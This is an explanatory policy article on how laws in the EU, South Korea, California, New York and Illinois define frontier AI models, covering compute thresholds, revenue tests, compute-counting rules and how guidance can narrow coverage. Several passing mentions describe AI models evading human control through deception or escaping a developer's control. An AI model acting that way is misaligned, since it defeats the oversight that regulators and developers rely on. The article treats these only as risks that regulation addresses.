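# Defining frontier AI models in statute, and how official guidance can narrow the definition

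## What a legal definition of a frontier model does

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models of their day, able to write software, answer questions on almost any subject and operate other programs. The European Union, South Korea and three American states now have laws aimed at them. Each law needs a definition to identify which models, or which of the companies that train them, its duties apply to.

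Legislators define frontier models in statute because the duties they impose cost money and the risks they worry about come from few models. In the findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lawmakers wrote that they wanted to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also conceded that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and need a further law. A developer that meets California's definition and has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. It must also report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts the penalty at up to $1 million per violation. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* cuts the reporting time to 72 hours, allows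 penalties of $3 million for repeat violations and charges large developers for the running costs of the office that supervises them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly independent audit. None of these duties apply to a developer whose models all fall just short of the definition.

Maldonado argued in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026) that a definition that is too wide burdens developers whose models pose nothing like catastrophic risk, while one that is too narrow lets dangerous models escape a regime built for them. Either mistake can also arise after enactment, even if the wording of the statute doesn't change.

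### Terms and scale

A model is a very large set of trained numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. A system is a product built around one or more models, with an interface, tools and instructions. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, points out that products such as OpenAI Codex and Claude Cowork, which let a model control a computer, are systems, so rules about models will not cover them. Drafters do not always distinguish the two terms. California's statute defines an AI model as a kind of "engineered or machine-based system", and South Korea's safety duties apply to systems.

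The three state laws define a developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold. The EU uses the term "provider" instead, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains as the entity that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A company that pays a contractor to do the training is therefore a provider in the EU. In California, it would be arguable whether the company had "initiated" the training and so counted as a developer.

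The state laws apply only to foundation models, which they define as models that are trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A chess program does not meet the last two conditions, no matter how much computing was used to train it.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each a single addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. Hardware makers use a confusingly similar abbreviation for operations per second, which is a measure of speed. The figures 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOPs recur in the law. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need about three years to reach 10^23, a little over 300 years to reach 10^25 and more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26. Developers finish in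 months because they run thousands of chips at once.

Many developers do not disclose their training compute, so the research group Epoch AI estimates it from hardware, training time, model size or test scores. The image generator Stable Diffusion 3 was below 10^23. Epoch puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2.1 × 10^25, and xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26. It puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3.4 × 10^25, based on remarks by Anthropic that suggest training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch's estimates from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. In mid-2025 it listed 22 models for which it thought the figure was under 10^25 but could not rule out a higher one.

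Compute is in these laws as a stand-in for capability, which is harder to measure.

### The ladder of legal texts

What a definition covers depends on the statute and on the official texts and practices that rank below it, each easier to change than the one above.

The statute is the most authoritative source of the definition. In California, the legislature wrote the threshold of 10^26 operations into SB 53, so only the legislature can change it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General revise the definitions by regulation, but under the final version the state's Department of Technology recommends changes and lawmakers decide whether to adopt them.

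Regulations, which come next, are binding rules that an executive body makes under a power in the statute. The EU's version is the delegated act, which Parliament or the Council may object to. The clearest AI example is South Korea, where the compute figure is in an Enforcement Decree. The science ministry published the draft in September 2025 after more than 70 rounds of consultation, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*.

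Guidance is the third rung. It includes guidelines, circulars, memoranda and FAQs, in which officials explain how they will interpret the law without making new law. The EU's definition of a general-purpose AI model contains no compute figure, but the Commission's guidelines supply one. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text, though they allow for exceptions.

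Official legal advice is an opinion on the law's meaning from a government's own lawyers, such as an attorney general. The closest equivalent in AI law so far is a help desk in South Korea. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* describes how the Korean ministry runs it through a software industry association, giving companies case-specific guidance on their statutory obligations. This guidance can similarly help a company work out whether the law covers it, though it falls well short of a formal opinion.

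The lowest level is enforcement practice, meaning what officials actually investigate and punish. In South Korea, for example, the duties are in force, but the ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year in which it will generally defer investigations and fines, with exceptions for serious social harm such as loss of life.

Korea has been unusually thorough. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* sets out the country's full hierarchy of act, decree, notices and guidelines. By contrast, a comparison published on Mondaq in 2026 describes a Trump administration executive order that creates a voluntary regime for "frontier models", gives no compute figure, and leaves the choice of models to the director of the National Security Agency. The order has no statutory definition above it, so the director decides what counts as a frontier model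 under the regime.

### Amendment, clarification and narrowing

Narrowing here means an official act, short of amending the statute, that excludes models or developers the statute's text covers. It can happen on any rung below the first.

Amending a statute differs from narrowing it through guidance, even when the amendment shrinks the law a good deal, because legislators vote on the change and anyone can compare the old text with the new. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and signed amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version identified the biggest developers by their spending on compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amended version uses revenue instead, which leaves fewer developers with the heavier duties.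 Maldonado adds that the amendments also dropped distilled models, which are smaller models that inherit much of a larger model's behaviour at a fraction of its cost. California's bill was narrowed before it passed. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly lists a revenue test raised from $100 million to $500 million and the removal of all foundation models under the compute threshold.

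Clarification is harder to tell apart from narrowing, since both leave the statute's words unchanged. As a working distinction, an official reading clarifies when it chooses among meanings the words can bear, and narrows when it excludes something they plainly include. SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". If an agency announced that a modification is material once it uses more than a stated share of the original compute, that would be clarification. "Material" needs interpreting, and a sensible number would help developers without defeating the clause. If the agency instead left reinforcement learning out of the count, that would be narrowing, even if the agency called it a clarification, because the statute names reinforcement learning.

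Much real guidance falls between these two invented cases, including the Commission's 10^23 compute threshold. Officials needed some practical way to measure "significant generality". But a model trained with slightly less compute might still have wide abilities and fit the Act's wording. Whether it is covered would then depend largely on how readily officials use the exceptions.

### The definitions enacted by December 2026

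The table sets out the enacted tests. The wording of the EU's Article 3(63) comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, while the entry for Article 51 follows the European Commission's *Article 51*, consolidated at 27 July 2026. The EU dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. California's starting date comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The other American entries follow the legislatures' texts, and the Korean row follows the International Trade Administration's summary.

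| Law | Test | Figure | Who it covers | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(63) | Model displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks | None in the statute | Providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | High-impact capabilities, or a Commission decision that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
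| California SB 53 | Foundation model above a compute threshold | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Frontier developers; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | Foundation model above a compute threshold | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Frontier developers whose models someone develops, deploys or operates in New York; heavier duties above $500 million | 1 January 2027 |
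| Illinois SB 315 | Foundation model above a compute threshold | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Frontier developers; heavier duties above $500 million | 1 January 2027 for disclosure statements; 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Compute, together with state-of-the-art technology and a potential broad impact on fundamental rights | More than 10^26 FLOP | Operators of large-scale advanced AI systems | 22 January 2026; fines generally deferred for at least a year |

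The EU's 10^25 threshold is less decisive than the American 10^26. The Act presumes that a model above 10^25 has high-impact capabilities, but the provider can contest this, and the Commission can bring in a model below the threshold by decision. The three states define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so one trained with 9 × 10^25 is excluded, however capable it is. Summaries sometimes also blur the EU's two tiers. The comparison on Mondaq applies the 10^25 figure to all general-purpose AI models, although it concerns only those with systemic risk.

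A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million must still publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, and must still report critical safety incidents. But the main penalty clauses in New York and Illinois apply only to large frontier developers, so a developer below the revenue threshold faces no fine under those clauses if it ignores these duties.

In South Korea, the additional conditions seem to determine whether any model is covered. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reported that the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. By then, Epoch's estimate for Grok-3 was more than four times the Korean threshold, so either officials did not accept that estimate or the other two conditions kept the model out. Officials would be narrowing the definition if they read the conditions so strictly that no model could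 ever qualify, but not if they accurately reported that none yet does.

### How many models lie above each figure

The best-known projections come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025). It covers "notable" models, those that are state of the art, highly cited, widely used, expensive to train or historically important, and it counts training runs rather than releases. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one because the Chinese company DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. A law that requires a new report for each substantially modified version, as the three state laws do, could lead to more reports than these counts suggest.

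In 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and classed only 156 of them as notable. Its separate list of models above 10^25 FLOP had 33 publicly disclosed models by mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and Sexton cites an Epoch projection of 357 by 2030.

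Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch's data to pass 10^26. The median projection is about 30 notable models above that figure by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. This projection is based on the assumption that the compute used for the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, which implies a $200 billion computing cluster by the end of the decade. In the conservative scenario, investment in the largest cluster stalls at around $30 billion, and the counts are about 10 in 2027 and 61 in 2030. In the aggressive scenario, they are about 80 and 528.

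These are forecasts from the spring of 2025, even where later articles repeat them as if they were new. In May 2026 Sexton wrote that only a handful of models were believed to have passed 10^26, but the memo's sources for the counts are Epoch's own pages from 2025, so it is not independent evidence that the median was too high.

The upward trend in the number of models covered is more certain than the exact counts. No model on the market had crossed the 10^26 threshold when the Biden administration first used it, in a 2023 executive order since rescinded. In every one of Epoch AI's scenarios, dozens of models cross it by 2030, and probably hundreds. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. Officials who want to do neither may be tempted to interpret the definition more narrowly.

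## Choosing what the definition tests

SB 53 sets criteria for judging a definition, which California's Department of Technology must consider in its yearly recommendations, according to AGORA's database copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The department must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, ideally before training starts. It must also aim for definitions that are simple to apply and that someone other than the developer can verify.

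Legislators have seven main tests to choose from, and none does well on every count.

| Test | What it measures | When it is known | Who can check it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic used to train the model | Before training, as an estimate | Data centre operators, or auditors with the training records | Better methods produce the same abilities with less compute |
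| Measured capability | Performance on chosen tasks | After training, though developers can forecast it | Anyone with access to the model and the tests | Tests go out of date, and developers can tune models to them |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | After extensive testing, and never with certainty | Specialist evaluators | Requires the assessment that the law is meant to trigger |
| Novelty | Whether a model goes beyond earlier ones | After training, by comparison | Evaluators who can test old and new models | A dangerous model drops out once a newer one overtakes it |
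| Number of users | Reach | After release | Mainly the provider | Misses models used in-house and copies that people run themselves |
| Training cost | Money spent on computing | Before training, as an estimate | Anyone with the compute figure and market prices | Cheaper chips take large models below the line |
| Developer's revenue or spending | Size of the company | From accounts, often before training | Auditors and tax authorities | Reveals nothing about the model |

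Risk is closest to what legislators care about, but it is a poor test for deciding which models a law covers, because nobody can tell how risky a model is without the kind of assessment the law is meant to require. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which informed SB 53, described thresholds based on risk evaluations and observed impact as promising but said they still had practical problems to solve.

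If a novelty test decides which developers the regime covers, a developer could fall outside it because a rival had released a better model, even though its own model was as dangerous as before. Novelty works better as a trigger for a single duty. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, proposed in its Advanced AI Framework that a company publish a new report when a model is materially more capable, in one of four risk areas, than any covered model it has already deployed.

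The number of users is one of seven criteria that the European Commission weighs when deciding whether to designate a model, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI. It can support such a decision, but a definition that relied mainly on it would miss a model that a developer used only for its own research, even though such a model could still escape the developer's control.

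### Executive Order 14110: a purpose and a placeholder

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, introduced the first working compute threshold. The order defines its subject twice (Federal Register, 2023).

The first definition, in section 3(k), is of a "dual-use foundation model". The model had to be trained on broad data, contain at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that someone could "easily" modify to perform well at such tasks also met this condition, and adding safeguards did not take a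 model out of the definition. But a model with only eight billion parameters was outside the definition, however good it was at hacking.

The second definition, in section 4.2(b), was temporary. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for the models that companies would have to report, and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second also had to report them. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would pass 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

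The two definitions covered different models. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations that gave real help with a nerve agent could meet the broad definition but fall below the placeholder's threshold, while any model trained with 2 × 10^26 had to be reported, even if it had no dangerous skill. A developer could apply the placeholder with simple arithmetic, but the broad definition made the threshold's purpose clear to Commerce and outside observers. If the department had later chosen a figure that left out models capable of powerful cyberattacks, critics could have argued that it was inconsistent with section 3(k).

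President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). SB 53 has less of this structure. It defines a frontier model by adding a numerical threshold to a description of foundation models, and the aim of covering models "at the frontier" appears only in the instructions to the Department of Technology.

### SB 1047: from OR to AND

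SB 1047, an earlier and more demanding California bill by Senator Scott Wiener, passed the Senate on 21 May 2024 and the Assembly on 28 August, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The definition of a "covered model" changed between the Senate and Assembly votes.

The May text, which *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reproduces, covered a model that met either of two tests. The first was whether its training used more than 10^26 operations. The second was whether its training used enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform at least as well on common benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". Because the second test depended on what a developer could expect, the developer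 could apply it before training.

The year mattered because it fixed the standard at 2024 levels while training methods went on improving. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, reports estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a model trained with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations would meet the 2024 standard after two years. At the high end, about 3 × 10^22 would be enough, which is below the threshold the Commission now uses to identify any general-purpose model. The standard was also hypothetical. In Epoch's data, no model passed 10^26 operations until 2025, so developers would have had to estimate the performance of a model that nobody had released.

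According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, critics objected to both parts of the definition because they expected many models to pass 10^26 operations soon and feared that the performance test would gradually bring in smaller models. Wiener dropped the performance test and added a cost condition. The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. The developer had to calculate the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, so a company with its own chips could not rely on a low internal price. However, the bill left the assessment to the developer, provided it was reasonable.

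The table below shows the effect of the change. The second test is equivalent performance in the May text and a cost above $100 million in the final text.

| Compute above 10^26? | Second test met? | Joined by OR (May 2024) | Joined by AND (final text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Covered | Covered |
| Yes | No | Covered | Not covered |
| No | Yes | Covered | Not covered |
| No | No | Not covered | Not covered |

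If a definition joins a second condition to the compute test with OR, it covers models that meet either test or both, so the condition can only add models to those the compute test already covers. If it joins them with AND, it covers only models that meet both, so the condition can only remove models.

At first the cost condition excluded almost no additional models. Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin'* (2024) noted that 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million at the time. But the price of computing tends to fall, and the effective threshold was the larger of 10^26 operations and the number of operations that $100 million would buy. If prices fell by three quarters, $100 million would buy 4 × 10^26 operations, and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 would fall outside the definition even though no one had amended it. From 2027 a state agency could have set a new compute figure, but it could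 not have changed the cost condition, which the statute fixed apart from adjustments for inflation. The agency therefore could not have extended the definition to cover a capable model that was cheap to train.

The final text also shows how easily a stray "and" can leave a gap. Fine-tuning a covered model, or training it further on new data, produced a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Fine-tuning with less compute produced a "covered model derivative", which had its own rules, but again only if it cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a covered model nor a derivative, unless someone also combined it with other software.

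The choice between OR and AND also affects how easily officials can narrow a definition later. If a definition joins its conditions with AND, a strict reading of any one of them narrows the whole definition. SB 53 joins four conditions this way: broad training data, generality of output, adaptability to a wide range of tasks, and compute above 10^26. An official who wanted to exclude a specialised coding model would only need to read "generality" strictly. If a definition joins its conditions with OR, as the EU's Article 51 does, a model excluded by a strict reading of one condition may still be covered by the other.

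### How well compute tracks capability

More training compute generally produces a more capable model. Prediction error falls along a smooth curve as compute, data and model size grow together, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Practical skills improve less evenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions could barely do arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations.

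The relationship also shifts over time, because developers learn to get more from the same compute. To follow capability separately from compute, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They gave each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and fitted the equation

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

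to 1,324 test results, where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The fit uses no information about compute or dates.

On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 1.60 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, scores 2.22. Epoch estimates that Claude used about 1.6 times as much compute as GPT-4. It scored 0.62 higher, a larger gap than the 0.56 between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. This is only one pair of models, and the compute figures are estimates, but a law based only on compute would put the two in the same class, above the EU's threshold and below the American one. Across their whole data set, Ho and colleagues found that efficiency had improved at a rate broadly in line with earlier studies, though somewhat faster.

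An influential 2024 study estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated the source of this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small transformer, the modern type of language model, replaced its components one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient than with an LSTM, an older type of network, compared with the 21.7-fold gain they would have got by multiplying the separate results.

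They then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, and the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at one level of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one. They estimated it at about 77-fold for the amounts of compute used in 2017. By extending these curves, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, both of which are worth more at larger scale.

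*The Closing Window* warns that compute-based rules could become unworkable if someone could eventually train a dangerous model on a single consumer chip. Gundlach and colleagues found that small developers had gained much less from better methods than the headline estimates imply, which makes that prospect look further off. But they also found that the gains were largest for developers with the most compute, which is less reassuring for a fixed threshold of 10^26. Both inferences need some caution because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model, and the study covers only the initial phase of training.

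Distillation comes after that phase. Usually, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Maldonado lists three other ways to transfer capability cheaply from an existing model: storing weights at lower precision, removing weights that contribute little, and building a new model from parts of one already trained. The article doesn't measure how much capability survives each method, which a drafter would want to know when deciding whether to write a distillation clause.

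A count of training operations also leaves out the compute a model uses to answer. Newer models can work through a question at length before replying, and they tend to do better with a larger allowance. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet score above used a 64,000-token allowance for this working (a token is a word or part of one), so some of its lead over GPT-4 may be due to the allowance and not to training. *Beyond Training* (2026), which examines how governments might regulate the answering stage, cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying under a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse components of existing models, expand a model, or use unusually large amounts of compute on each answer. *Beyond Training* still recommends training thresholds as a first screen, but not as a way to govern what happens after training.

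### The case for compute and the case for capability

The best argument for compute is practical. A developer knows how many operations it has budgeted for before training starts, and data centre operators can check the figure afterwards. Fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring compute, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, although the rules on what to include leave room for argument. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies, which cannot afford training runs of that size. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports a comparison by the researchers Heim and Koessler, who called compute an "initial filter" and preferred it to parameter count because it is easier to monitor. Officials also have less to interpret in a number than in a phrase like "high-impact capabilities".

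However, compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that definitions built on layers of proxies tend to drift from their purpose, especially once companies have a reason to stay below the threshold. A capability test removes one of these proxies. It would cover a distilled model as capable as the original and exempt a large model that turned out to be mediocre. Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write and update a capability-based definition.

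A capability test is difficult to write into a definition. A single score like the one from Ho and colleagues would be simple, but the ten leading models in their data were within about 0.2 units of each other, so a threshold anywhere near the top would separate models that are almost equal. A single score would also average skills that differ greatly in importance. In the same data, Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than expected from their overall score, and worse on a benchmark that involved images. A legislature worried about cyberattacks would need tests specific to hacking, with rules on who runs them and how much time and computing the model gets.

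The United States is now trying a capability test. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency chooses the covered models using classified tests of cyber capability, which the order required within 60 days. Companies that volunteer then give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before other trusted partners receive it. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the decision rests with an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body. Keeping hacking tests secret makes sense, because attackers could learn from them and developers could train for them. But a secret test cannot meet most of the criteria on California's checklist. A developer cannot work out in advance whether its model is covered, and outsiders cannot check the result. The Congressional Research Service warned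 that narrowly drawn criteria could leave gaps in coverage. If officials later narrowed the classified criteria, the public would probably never know.

The choice of test depends largely on when the duties begin. SB 1047 required developers to protect a covered model against theft, and to be able to shut it down, before they began to train it. A test that needs a finished model cannot trigger these duties, so the bill had to rely on a forecast based on compute or cost. SB 53 mostly requires documents when a developer deploys a model, and by then the developer can have tested it. A law like SB 53 would probably work better if it used compute to decide which developers must test their models, and the test results to decide which of those developers have heavier duties. It would still miss dangerous models below the compute threshold unless the definition also covered models that meet an alternative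 criterion, such as designation by the Commission.

### Tests of revenue and spending

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* described general thresholds based on the developer as undesirable in present conditions. Legislators have still combined them with compute thresholds to keep the most expensive duties away from small companies. SB 53's $500 million test counts all gross revenue of a frontier developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year, whatever its source. A carmaker that trained one model above 10^26 operations could therefore meet the revenue test through car sales.

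A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, also tests developers' spending in its definitions. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan were among its sponsors in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Any developer with a model above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. (The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) misprints the figure as "10✖26", or 260 operations, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives it correctly.) A large frontier developer must also have had both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. The same two conditions apply to a very large frontier developer, with thresholds of $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

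The discussion draft that came before the bill used only revenue tests, with thresholds of $50 million and $500 million a year, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and $400 million in AI spending over three years would have been in the draft's top tier, but it is in neither of the bill's higher tiers.

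Anthropic's June 2026 framework covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and pass one of two yearly size tests: AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research and development spending above $1 billion. The company has since shared a draft bill with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges in the framework that legislators may later need a capability threshold, because dangerous models may take less compute to train.

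The differences appear in the case of a laboratory that has spent $2 billion on AI development and trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, but has no revenue or affiliates.

| Test | Condition for the heavier duties | $2 billion spent in one year | $2 billion spread evenly over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Revenue above $500 million | Not met | Not met |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Revenue above $50 million AND spending of at least $1 billion, over 36 months | Not met | Not met |
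| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Revenue above $5 billion AND spending of at least $10 billion, over 36 months | Not met | Not met |
| Anthropic's proposal | AI revenue above $500 million a year OR research spending above $1 billion a year | Met | Not met |

SB 53 would require only the basic transparency and incident reports from the laboratory, not a safety framework or summaries of its risk assessments. The FRONTIER Act would treat it similarly, except that the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order against it, as against any frontier developer. A first contract worth $51 million would make the laboratory a large developer under the federal bill but would not change its status under SB 53. If a company with $600 million in revenue in the previous calendar year bought control of the laboratory, SB 53's heavier duties would apply to the laboratory because the statute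 counts affiliates' revenue.

Size tests usually exist because small companies cannot afford the paperwork, but that reason doesn't apply to a company with $2 billion to spend. Revenue has the advantage of appearing in accounts and tax returns, while AI spending is easier to reclassify. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by counting all amounts paid or incurred for AI development, training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however the company accounts for them. A drafter who wanted to cover the laboratory in both columns could take this definition and the 36-month period from the federal bill, and join the spending and revenue tests with "or", as Anthropic does.

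## Writing the rule that counts training compute

A threshold of 10^26 operations has no fixed meaning until the law specifies which operations count. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large collection of text. It uses another 1.5 × 10^25 for later training, 10^25 to generate artificial training data and 3 × 10^25 on runs that it abandons. The total is 8 × 10^25 if only pre-training counts, and adding the other items in order raises it to 9.5 × 10^25, 1.05 × 10^26 and 1.35 × 10^26. Only the last two totals are above the threshold.

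### Estimating the number of operations

Developers estimate their training compute, and an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes two ways of doing it. One uses the size of the model and the amount of data:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to calculate how the parameter should change, or about six in total. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 operations. A model with a trillion parameters would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

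The formula is for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large models send each token through only a small part of the network. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion of them per token, training it on 10 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^24 operations. Putting the full trillion into the formula would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

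The alternative is to work from chip-hours:

operations ≈ chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach. The Commission's example is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train on chips with a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations a second. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, training took 1.08 × 10^23 operations, slightly above the figure the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models. At 46%, the total would be slightly below that figure. A data centre operator would know the number of chips and the hours, but might have to rely on the developer's figure for utilisation.

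The two methods can also disagree because developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. Chip-hours can include this repeated work, while the formula based on parameters does not. The Commission lets providers leave the repeated work out.

Providers may use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 in good faith for a model that used 1.04 × 10^25. SB 53 has no margin of error and no prescribed method. It counts both integer and floating-point operations, whereas the AI Act's threshold refers only to floating-point operations. A developer that trained a model largely in integer arithmetic could try to argue that most of its work did not count towards the EU threshold.

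### Which operations count

Under California's SB 53, the compute total must "include" the computing used for the original training run. It must also include any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its weights according to how well it did. The clause does not mention synthetic data (training data that a model has generated), abandoned runs, or the training of other models that help to produce the final one. Because the clause uses the word "include", one could argue that some of these count too.

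The Commission's guidelines are more detailed but awkward to use. The main text refers readers to paragraphs 115 and 116 for the meaning of training compute, but in the version dated 18 July 2025 those paragraphs cover enforcement dates and future reviews. The definitions are in paragraphs 118 and 119, in Annex A.1.

Training compute has two definitions. For a model without systemic risk, it means only the operations that contribute directly to updating the model's parameters. A small model with 9 × 10^22 operations of parameter updates and 3 × 10^22 of synthetic data generation would therefore stay below 10^23, even though the two together exceed it. To decide whether a model has passed 10^25 operations, providers must instead use cumulative compute, which as a general rule includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

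| Operations spent on | SB 53 | Commission's guidelines, for the 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Count | Count |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer | Count | Count |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Not mentioned | Count, including data the developer throws away |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Not mentioned | Need not count |
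| Failed experiments | Not mentioned | Need not count if they helped only by teaching the staff something |
| Training reward models, which score a model's attempts | Arguably part of reinforcement learning | Need not count |
| Earlier training of weights that the developer reuses or merges | Count if the weights are those of "a preceding foundation model" | Count |
| Training the teacher in distillation | Not mentioned | Need not count |
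| Safety tests and other evaluations | Not mentioned | Need not count |

The Commission says that its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. It could therefore move models across the threshold by revising the annex, without changing the figure of 10^25.

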